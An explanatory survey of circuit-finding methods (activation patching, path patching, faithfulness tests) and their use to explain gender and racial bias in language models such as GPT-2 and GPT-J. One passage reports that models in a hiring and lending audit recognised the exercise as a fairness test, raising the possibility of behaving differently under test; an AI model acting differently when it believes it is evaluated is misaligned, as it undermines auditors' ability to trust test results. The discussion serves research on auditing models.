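# Causal circuits in neural networks and whether they explain fairness-relevant decisions

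## Circuits, activation patching and fair decisions

A circuit is a small subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. The behaviour can be trivial, such as completing a sentence with the right name, or it can carry legal weight, as when a model scores a job application lower because the name suggests a Black applicant. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, tries to explain a network's output by the computations inside it. Since about 2020, some of this work has dealt with gender, race and nationality. Researchers first studied small language models on single sentences, and later had larger models act as recruiters, admissions officers, mortgage lenders and doctors in simulations.

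A circuit may reproduce a network's behaviour almost perfectly even when that behaviour is a poor measure of unfairness. Judging these studies therefore requires some vocabulary from the study of both networks and discrimination.

### The network as a graph

Most of the studies concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's, so information about the name at the top of a loan application can reach the last token, where the model produces its answer. MLP blocks transform each token's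 stream separately.

Because components only add, the stream after the last layer $L$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the input, and the other terms are the contributions of the heads and the MLP block of layer $k$. The network converts the final stream into logits, one raw score for every possible next token. The difference between the logits for "approve" and "deny" measures how far the model leans towards approval, and the components' contributions to this difference add together.

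This structure makes it natural to draw the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads, MLP blocks or smaller units like neurons, and its edges carry one node's output to another. Since all components share one stream, a head in a late layer can read what any earlier component wrote, so even a small model has tens of thousands of edges. A circuit contains a small part of them. Two published circuits that later researchers use as reference points have 24 and 963 edges.

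Researchers disagree about whether heads and neurons are the right pieces to cut a network into. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that attention heads have the same problem. Some studies therefore use features, which are directions in the stream's numbers that correspond to one concept, as their nodes instead.

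### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers interfere with them. The standard technique is activation patching, which needs a pair of inputs. The clean input is the one under study, say a loan application. The corrupted input matches it except for the cue of interest, here the applicant's name. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store every component's output.
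2. Run it on the corrupted input and store those outputs too.
3. Run it again on one of the two inputs, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with the value stored from the other run. Let everything after that point compute as usual, and measure how the final score has moved.

The third run can patch in either direction. Putting a corrupted signal into a clean run tests necessity. A fall in the score means the model's behaviour depended on that component's clean signal. Restoring a clean signal in a corrupted run tests sufficiency, and if the score recovers, that signal was enough to bring the behaviour back.

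*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with a toy example that the necessity and sufficiency tests can find different heads. Suppose the score is high only if two heads both carry the clean name's signal. Corrupting either head in the clean run lowers the score, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring either one in the corrupted run does nothing, since the other is still corrupted, so the sufficiency test misses both. If either head alone is enough, corrupting one leaves the score unchanged because the other still carries the signal, while restoring one brings the score all the way back. An investigator who corrupted one head at a time in this second case would wrongly conclude that neither head passes on the applicant's race.

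The problem is general. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the effect of patching a signal in and the effect of removing it depend on two generally unrelated quantities, and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. Restoring a head in a late layer also restores whatever earlier components had fed into it, so a late component can look sufficient when the important computation happened earlier.

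Patching can also target a single edge, replacing one component's signal only in the input to one later component. This separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components. Patching tens of thousands of edges one by one is slow, so researchers have automated the search, often with a gradient-based approximation that scores all the edges at once.

### Which difference does the patch trace?

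Activation patching finds only the components that respond to what differs between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them identifies the components that handle the person, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country. The same applies to a loan application submitted under two names. Components that weigh income and debt receive the same figures in both runs, so they mostly drop out, and the remaining circuit explains the difference the name makes but not why the model approves applications in the first place.

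The choice of corrupted input therefore matters a great deal. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If a corrupted name differs from the clean one in race, but also in how common it is or what social class it suggests, the resulting circuit reflects all of these differences together. For a task built on names, Mueller and colleagues used only names that every model they tested handles as a single token, so that the two inputs line up position by position. A study of race with the same restriction would lean towards common names, which are not a random sample of any group.

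Ablation is the broader term for switching off part of a network. One can set the signal to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, as patching with a corrupted signal does. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the last method. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a component that suddenly outputs zero may push the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

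### Faithfulness, with numbers

A candidate circuit needs a test as a whole. The usual one ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour survives. With $m$ for the score, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component ablated. If ablation means "replace with the value from the corrupted run", then $m(\varnothing)$ is simply the model's score on the corrupted input. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the formula in this form. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing of the gap between the two inputs, and a value of 1 that it recovers all of it.

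Take a made-up model with these approve-minus-deny scores:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean: the application as submitted | 2.0 |
| Corrupted: same application, name associated with another group | 0.5 |
| Clean, with one head's output taken from the corrupted run | 1.4 |
| Candidate circuit on the clean input, everything else from the corrupted run | 1.7 |

The name makes a difference of 1.5 points. Corrupting the one head removes 0.6 points, or 0.6 / 1.5 = 40% of that difference. The circuit's faithfulness is (1.7 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 80%.

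A score of 80% is at the top of the range that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit, which they say explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. They add that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* sets a higher standard, counting a circuit as faithful only from 85% upwards. The score also depends on the baseline. Dividing the circuit's score by the full model's score without first subtracting a baseline would give 1.7 / 2.0 = 85%, but an empty circuit would then score 25%.

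The unit of measurement also matters. If "approve" and "deny" were the only possible answers, the scores 2.0 and 0.5 would correspond to approval probabilities of 88% and 62%. Measured in probabilities, the head carries about 30% of the gap instead of 40%, and the circuit's faithfulness is 86%. Measured in decisions, there is no gap, because the model leans towards approval under both names. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to it roughly linearly, whereas the same change in logits can move a probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on where it starts. They also warn that all-or-nothing measures can hide real contributors. This is sound advice for finding components, but the decision is what affects the applicant, so a study that explains a shift in logits still has to show that the shift changes any decisions.

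The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the two names had produced scores of 2.00 and 1.95, a circuit that scored 2.10 would be rated 300% faithful. Barez and colleagues mention this weakness for a closely related measure, which can be far above 1 or below 0. The problem matters in practice because bias in recent models is often small on average. Averaging over many applications can hide errors in individual cases. For example, a circuit that recovers 130% of the gap for one applicant and 30% for another also averages 80%.

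A more basic objection is that ablating the rest of the network may change what the circuit itself computes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size, checking whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduced the full model's answers on fresh prompts. Among circuits from four automated search methods, the higher score went to the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. The error rate depended heavily on the method of ablation. For circuits that the researchers had altered by hand, on a task of comparing years, it was 4.4% when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues suggest that the surviving components receive unfamiliar signals from the ablated ones and compute something else in response. When they restored some of the original signals,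 96 of 100 selected wrong rankings reversed. Their own test also runs each circuit with replaced signals, so it doesn't show the undisturbed mechanism either, and many of the wrong rankings with ordinary replacement signals involved small differences. Still, a faithfulness score is close to meaningless unless the method of ablation is reported, and a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one circuit is better than another.

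Two other properties, completeness and minimality, need their own tests. A circuit is complete if it contains every part that contributes, including backups, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts.

### What counts as an unfair decision

The simplest measure of unfairness is the difference in outcomes between two groups, which is the share of one group that receives a favourable decision minus the share of the other. It does not show why the shares differ.

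A paired audit narrows down the cause by comparing decisions on two applications that are identical except for a cue to a protected attribute, usually the name. Economists developed the method with fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to fourteen language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. A large field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points among American employers. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

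A model could have no average gap between groups and still decide thousands of cases by the name, because pairs that favor one group can cancel out pairs that favor the other. The 2.12-point gap is the net result of 953 pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a callback and 443 in which only the Black-named one did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, the decision depended on the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them.

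Counterfactual fairness is a notion for the individual case. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. For someone from group $s^-$ with profile $o$, *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) puts the condition as

$$P(\hat{y}_{s^+} \mid s^-, o) = P(\hat{y}_{s^-} \mid s^-, o)$$

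so that the chance of a favourable decision $\hat{y}$ stays the same after a hypothetical change of group to $s^+$. This looks like a paired audit, but it can ask for much more. Had the applicant belonged to another group, the school, the address and the employment history might have been different too, and a causal model has to specify which. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, stresses that different causal models can fit the same data and still disagree about which decisions are fair. Swapping the name and holding all else constant amounts to one rather thin assumption about what race changes.

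American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that doesn't mention the attribute still falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. A paired audit can provide evidence of disparate treatment. It cannot detect that a model marks down everyone with a gap in employment, even if such gaps are more common in one group, because both applications in the pair contain the same gap. A circuit extracted from such pairs has the same limitation, however faithful it is. Separate legal rules govern what a lender must tell a refused applicant.

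### What a circuit could add

Activation patching and the paired audit both start from two inputs that differ in one cue. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) switches the sensitive attribute in the clean input to create the corrupted one, then patches layer by layer to locate where the switch takes effect. But the audit already shows whether changing the cue changes the decision, with much less work and without access to the model's internals, so extracting a circuit needs a further justification.

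Finding a circuit might help with repair, since knowing where the name enters the computation might make it possible to change only that part. It might also show whether an audit's findings apply to cues the audit didn't test. An audit's results hold for the cue and format it used, and other cues can give other results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Tonneau and colleagues found, across 14.8 million prompts, that different cues for the same group change a model's responses in only partly overlapping ways. A circuit might show whether a name, a dialect and a neighbourhood feed into one internal signal for race or several. If there is only one, a finding about names would carry over to the other cues.

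Audits of current models have also become hard to interpret. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. A candidate's place in the list shifted the ranking at least as much as any demographic cue. When the models compared identical applications side by side and were asked about the exercise in their own words, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. How a model behaves in a test it can recognise is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and Barez and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons to look inside a model.

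This is a weaker argument for circuits than it first appears. Researchers extract circuits from the same kind of artificial pairs, so if a model behaves differently when the prompt looks like a test, the circuit describes how the model behaves under test. A null result is also a problem, because it leaves hardly any gap for a circuit to explain.

Access to a model's internals also does not guarantee better predictions. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of purpose-built models, varies whether a model's explanations of its own behaviour are truthful, absent or misleading. Where they were truthful, questioning the model without access to its internals matched or beat every method that used them. An automated programme of 78 experiments then found only modest gains over a simple gradient-based method. Although the benchmark is not about discrimination, it sets the standard of comparison for circuits,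 which have to give an investigator information that more and better-chosen paired applications would not. For every circuit that researchers have offered as an explanation of a biased decision, it remains an open question what that information is and when the evidence behind it is good enough to trust.

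## Gender and occupation in GPT-2

The choice between "he" and "she" after a job title was one of the first social biases that researchers traced through a language model's internals. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), using GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019.

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a treatment works. Vig and colleagues give the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and the mediator is a neuron or an attention head. Language models are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a researcher can run the same sentence through a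 model under any number of conditions, while a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

### The bias ratio

After the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. Vig and colleagues measure the bias of a prompt $u$ as a ratio:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun} \mid u)}$$

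For the nurse, the ratio is 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14. A ratio below 1 means that the model leans towards the stereotype, and the paper treats a ratio of exactly 1 as no bias.

They then replace "nurse" with "man". The probability of "he" rises to 31.5%, that of "she" falls to 2.4%, and the ratio becomes 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

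To find out how much of this runs through a component $z$, they mix the two runs. For the indirect effect, the prompt still contains "nurse", but $z$ takes the value it would have if the prompt contained "man". For the direct effect, the prompt contains "man" and $z$ keeps its "nurse" value. Averaged over all prompts:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right] \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

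If patching one head raised the nurse's ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that head would have an indirect effect of 1. This use of activation patching tests necessity.

The total effect can be large even when the bias is small. If GPT-2 had given "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", the ratio would be 1, but the total effect would still be 12.1, because "man" normally takes "he" in English. The two prompts differ in more than a stereotype, since "nurse" names a job and "man" names a sex. A component that carries the effect may therefore be part of how GPT-2 normally makes pronouns agree with nouns. A paired audit would instead compare a male nurse with a female nurse.

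The output also isn't a decision about anyone. Vig and colleagues class this kind of bias as a representational harm, which concerns how a group is portrayed, rather than an allocative harm, which concerns who gets a job or a loan.

### Ten heads and 4% of the neurons

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] was fired because", with 169 professions. The average total effect on these 2,873 sentences was about 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. In the trained model, it was much larger for stereotypically female professions (129) than for stereotypically male ones (15).

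The researchers patched neurons only at the profession word. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in the word embedding or the first hidden layer. Some of this concentration follows from the design. The embedding is the model's initial list of numbers for a word, so patching all of it at "nurse" is the same as typing "man" instead, and must produce the full effect.

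The analysis of attention heads used other sentences, mainly from WinoBias, a dataset that tests whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" points to the nurse and "was screaming" to the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he". Patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads selected by a step-by-step search were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun directly to the stereotypical candidate, and one in layer 4 attended to the other person.

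The 10 heads may not fully account for the behaviour. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, so patching all 144 gives the net result of heads that increase it and heads that reduce it. A few heads that increase the effect can match that net result even when much of the relevant activity is in other heads.

They also asked whether the components work together. For heads, the sum of the individual effects differed from the joint effect by 0.7 to 11.3%, and they concluded that heads act mostly independently. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3, which they took as a sign of synergy. Much of this contrast could arise without any interaction, because the effects are percentage changes in a ratio. If ten components each raise the ratio by 50%, their individual effects sum to 5, but together they multiply it by 1.5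 ten times, for an effect of about 57. Small percentage changes, however, add almost exactly, and the total effect on WinoBias was only 0.25.

Later work also suggests that the heads are not fully independent. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, patched pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small on WinoBias and found joint effects well above or below the sum of the heads' individual effects. They also use a ratio, so the same caution applies, but ranking heads by patching them one at a time can clearly miss combinations that matter.

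### Fine-tuning ten heads

If a few heads carry the bias, it should be possible to repair the model by retraining only those. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, tried this on GPT-2 small. They combined the 17 templates with 299 professions, which gave 5,083 sentences, paired each with a version containing "man" or "woman", and searched for the important heads in three ways:

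- They applied causal mediation analysis to each head and kept the ten with the largest indirect effects.
- They ran ACDC, an automated circuit search that removes connections whose ablation barely changes the score.
- They trained a mask, which they call DiffMask+, that gives each head a weight between 0 and 1. The training rewards a large swing in the pronoun, and penalises using many heads or disturbing the model's other predictions.

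Five heads appeared in the top 10 of all three methods. Three random picks of 10 heads out of 144 would share about 0.05 heads on average, so the agreement is not luck. It suggests that the search method matters little. But every search used the same sentences and replacement words, so the agreement doesn't show whether the result would hold for other sentences.

Most of the selected heads were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found the important ones in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset. The two studies also examined different steps. To produce "she" after "The nurse said that", attention heads have to move information from "nurse" to the last word, which is where Chintam and colleagues patched. In the WinoBias sentences that Vig and colleagues used, the pronoun is already in the text, and the heads connect it to one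 of two people.

They then retrained parts of the model on 25,844 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and compared the result on three measures of bias. Each is the share of cases in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 0.50 means no overall leaning. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and covers more than jobs. From WinoBias they used sentences whose syntax determines whom the pronoun refers to. Professions is the dataset they had used to find the heads. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

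| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2 small) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 |
| Full model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 |
| 10 random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 |
| All attention in the last 4 layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 |
| 10 heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 |
| 10 heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 |

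The scores for the ACDC heads are identical to those for the mediation heads. On CrowS-Pairs, retraining the selected heads clearly worked better than any other option. Retraining the DiffMask+ heads removed roughly a third of the model's bias, while retraining random heads removed none. On WinoBias, retraining the selected heads brought no significant improvement and did slightly worse than retraining random heads. Retraining the full model or the last four layers worked best. On the Professions set, every kind of retraining helped a little, but even in the best results the model still chose the stereotyped pronoun in 81% of cases.

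Retraining a few heads harms the model much less than retraining all of it, as Chintam and colleagues emphasise, because it changes few parameters. The choice of heads does not explain the difference. Retraining ten random heads raised perplexity about as much as retraining the selected ones, and retraining the last four attention layers raised it less than either.

They suggest that the measures disagree because the datasets test different forms of bias, some implicit and some explicit, which different components may represent. That is plausible, but it would mean they located the heads for one form of bias. What else these heads control is an open question.

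### Does a successful repair confirm the location?

Reducing the bias by retraining ten heads does not prove that those heads explain it. Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts rather than biases in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

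To locate a fact, Hase and colleagues added random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model could no longer complete it, then restored the original signals a few layers at a time. For the sentence that places the Space Needle in a city, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring certain layers brought the answer back, those layers are supposed to store the fact. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model state something false, and checked whether edits worked better in the layers that the tracing had identified.

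The tracing results did not predict how well edits would work. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of a ROME edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other layers tested except the last.

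Hase and colleagues conclude that a successful edit at a suspected location doesn't show that editing works in proportion to the strength of the localisation, that the location is necessary, or that the same change could not be made elsewhere. In one variant of their editing task, tracing results were linked to editing success, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

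The evidence is limited for gender bias because the study edits facts in MLP layers, whereas Chintam and colleagues retrained attention heads. They also retrained random heads as a control, which many studies omit, and on CrowS-Pairs the random heads failed where the selected ones succeeded. But the selected heads were mostly in the last four layers, while the random heads came from anywhere in the network. A stricter control would have drawn ten random heads from the 48 in those layers, to separate the effect of the selected heads from the effect of retraining late layers. On WinoBias and the Professions set, retraining all the attention in those layers did at least as well as retraining the selected heads, so those two measures give no evidence that the ten selected heads matter more than the rest.

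Another difficulty is that the important heads change when the model is retrained. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) retrained GPT-2 small in different ways and repeated the mediation analysis on each version. In the original model, the top three heads for a WinoBias-style sentence were in layer 0. After training on text with the gendered words swapped, a common debiasing method, they were in layers 1 and 5. After training to detect toxic comments, with no debiasing, they were in layer 10. The neurons with the largest effects were in the first two layers in every version.

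Localisation could explain why the strongest heads changed after debiasing, since repairing the heads responsible would move others to the top of the list. It does not explain why training for an unrelated task also changed them, or why the strongest heads before training differed from those Vig and colleagues had found in layers 4 and 5 of the same model, using the same kind of sentence. Jeoung and Diesner looked at only a few heads and two example sentences, so this is weak evidence about any particular head. It is still a good reason not to treat a list of heads as a lasting description of a model. An auditor who had checked the original heads would have to start again after every round of training.

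### Larger models

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and these results are mainly of historical interest. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect on WinoBias grew with model size, from 0.25 in GPT-2 small to 1.05 in the largest GPT-2, which has 13 times as many parameters. The steep drop in neuron effects after the embedding did not appear in the same form in any of the five models they tested outside the GPT-2 family. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study of gender bias in models that process images and text, still cites the 4% figure as a finding that gender bias is sparse.

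The account that has held up best comes from *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024). They applied the noise-and-restore method to the largest GPT-2 and GPT-J, using 1,000 sentences about occupations. The early MLP blocks at the occupation word and the late attention blocks at the last word of the sentence stood out. This suggests that early layers add gender associations to a word like "nurse", and late heads then carry them to the position where the model chooses a pronoun. That would explain why Vig and colleagues found early neurons and Chintam and colleagues found late heads.

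Cai and colleagues also offer the best counterexample to Hase and colleagues. They edited MLP weights at different depths so that occupations would no longer favour "he" or "she". On the Professions set, the average gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns in GPT-J was 23.4 percentage points before editing. It fell to 7.5 points when they edited layers 3 to 8, which they had identified by tracing, and to 12.8 when they edited middle layers. When they edited layers near the top, the gap was still 23.1 points. The three edits ranked in the same order in two Llama models.

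The two findings are compatible. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters a lot, but that tracing an individual fact doesn't show which layer to choose. Cai and colleagues compared averages for whole groups of layers, which cannot show whether tracing works for a given occupation. The late edits also fail for a simpler reason, which is that attention heads have already copied the information from the occupation word, so changing that word's signals comes too late.

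Other studies have also located bias in a few layers, but not always the same ones. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) reports that bias is concentrated in specific layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on BERT that found the heads most biased by gender and race in the last layer, and a later attempt at mitigation that pruned heads only there. Restricting the search to last-layer heads would miss the early MLP blocks. Locating a behaviour and then intervening there remains the standard approach, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, around it.

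*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a study of a newer model, found nothing so concentrated. It examined how models respond to writing styles that linguists associate with women or men. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version had more hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", words like "we", and expressive adjectives, and the other was more direct. Models tended to answer the first version in plainer, less formal language. Asking the model to sign off with a typically male or female name had no measurable effect on the answers, so an audit that varied only the name would have missed the difference.

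To find where the wording takes effect, they patched the 28-layer model Llama-3.2-3B one layer at a time on 1,034 pairs of prompts. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, then declined slowly to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. The standard deviation across prompts was about 3.5, so no layer stands out.

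This doesn't refute the results on GPT-2, since the two experiments measure different things. Patching a whole layer cannot show whether a few neurons within it produce the effect. KL divergence counts every change in the predicted next word, including those unrelated to gender, and the two versions of a prompt differ in many words. Human raters also found the women-associated versions less realistic, rating them 3.35 on a five-point scale against 4.33 for the others, so the patching results may partly reflect awkward phrasing.

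Van Koevering and Field also tested whether the effect could be removed at layer 5, where a simple classifier could tell the two styles apart with 98.8% accuracy. While the model was writing, they added the direction that separates the styles to that layer's signals. A moderate push towards the women-associated style produced more hedging, and twice that push made the model repeat the same few words. Even a moderate push the other way broke the structure of the text. The model needed the same signals that carried information about style to write coherently.

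## The indirect object circuit and how circuits are tested

Later studies of bias borrow many of their tests from research on a small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. The task has nothing to do with fairness, but it has one right answer and a simple rule that produces it, so researchers can check a proposed circuit more strictly than an explanation of a biased decision. Other researchers have since retested the circuit many times, and the weaknesses they found also affect circuits for bias.

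### The task

The rule is to list the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discard the one that appears twice, and output the one left. To find out whether GPT-2 small does something like this, Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

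For the corrupted inputs, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over these sentences, computed separately for each template. This removes the information about which name repeats but keeps whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the grammar and the fact that a name should come next.

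### Path patching

An attention head at a given position in the text reads from that position and earlier ones. It compares a query from its own position with a key from each token it can read, and copies a value from the tokens that match best. An early head can therefore influence a later one by changing the later head's query, keys or values. Ordinary activation patching combines all of these effects with the early head's direct effect on the answer.

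Path patching isolates one route from a sending head to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted sentence, and store every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but take the sender's output from the corrupted run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Save the signal that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only the receiver's signal with the saved one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the score.

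If the score falls, the sender was passing useful information to the receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences and traced the circuit backwards from the output.

Their first receiver was the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Only a few late heads had much effect on the score. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from 0) lowered it. At the last word these heads attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the score, because they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

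Next they took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched these four, the name movers attended more to "John". In normal operation, then, the four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. One step further back, they found heads that are active at the second "John" and pass on the information that the name has occurred before. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

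| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name occurred earlier, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
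| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do little until the name movers are gone, then replace them |

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with the output these heads produce when the two people swap roles. The score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The account is incomplete, however, because it barely covers the MLP blocks, and ablating all of those after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

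The circuit also led Wang and colleagues to a weakness in the model. The heads rely on detecting a repeated name, so repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence about John's gift, both names appeared twice, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. The same doubt applies to circuits for bias, which are useful to an auditor only if they lead to findings that testing more paired applications would have missed.

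### How a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ is the full model's average score and $F(C)$ is the average score when only the circuit $C$ is intact. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's performance. They don't subtract a baseline, so this figure isn't directly comparable with scores that have a baseline subtracted.

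A high score does not guarantee that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Imagine a model in which two separate sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, each do the whole task, and either one is enough. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the mechanism. The completeness test is designed to catch this. For every set of components $K$ inside the circuit, this number should be small:

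$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

The test removes the same parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that their scores fall by the same amount. In the example, if $K$ is all of $C_1$, nothing is left of the circuit and its score drops sharply, while the full model still has $C_2$ and does the task as before.

Minimality asks whether every component $v$ is needed. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which this number is large:

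$$\left|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\right|$$

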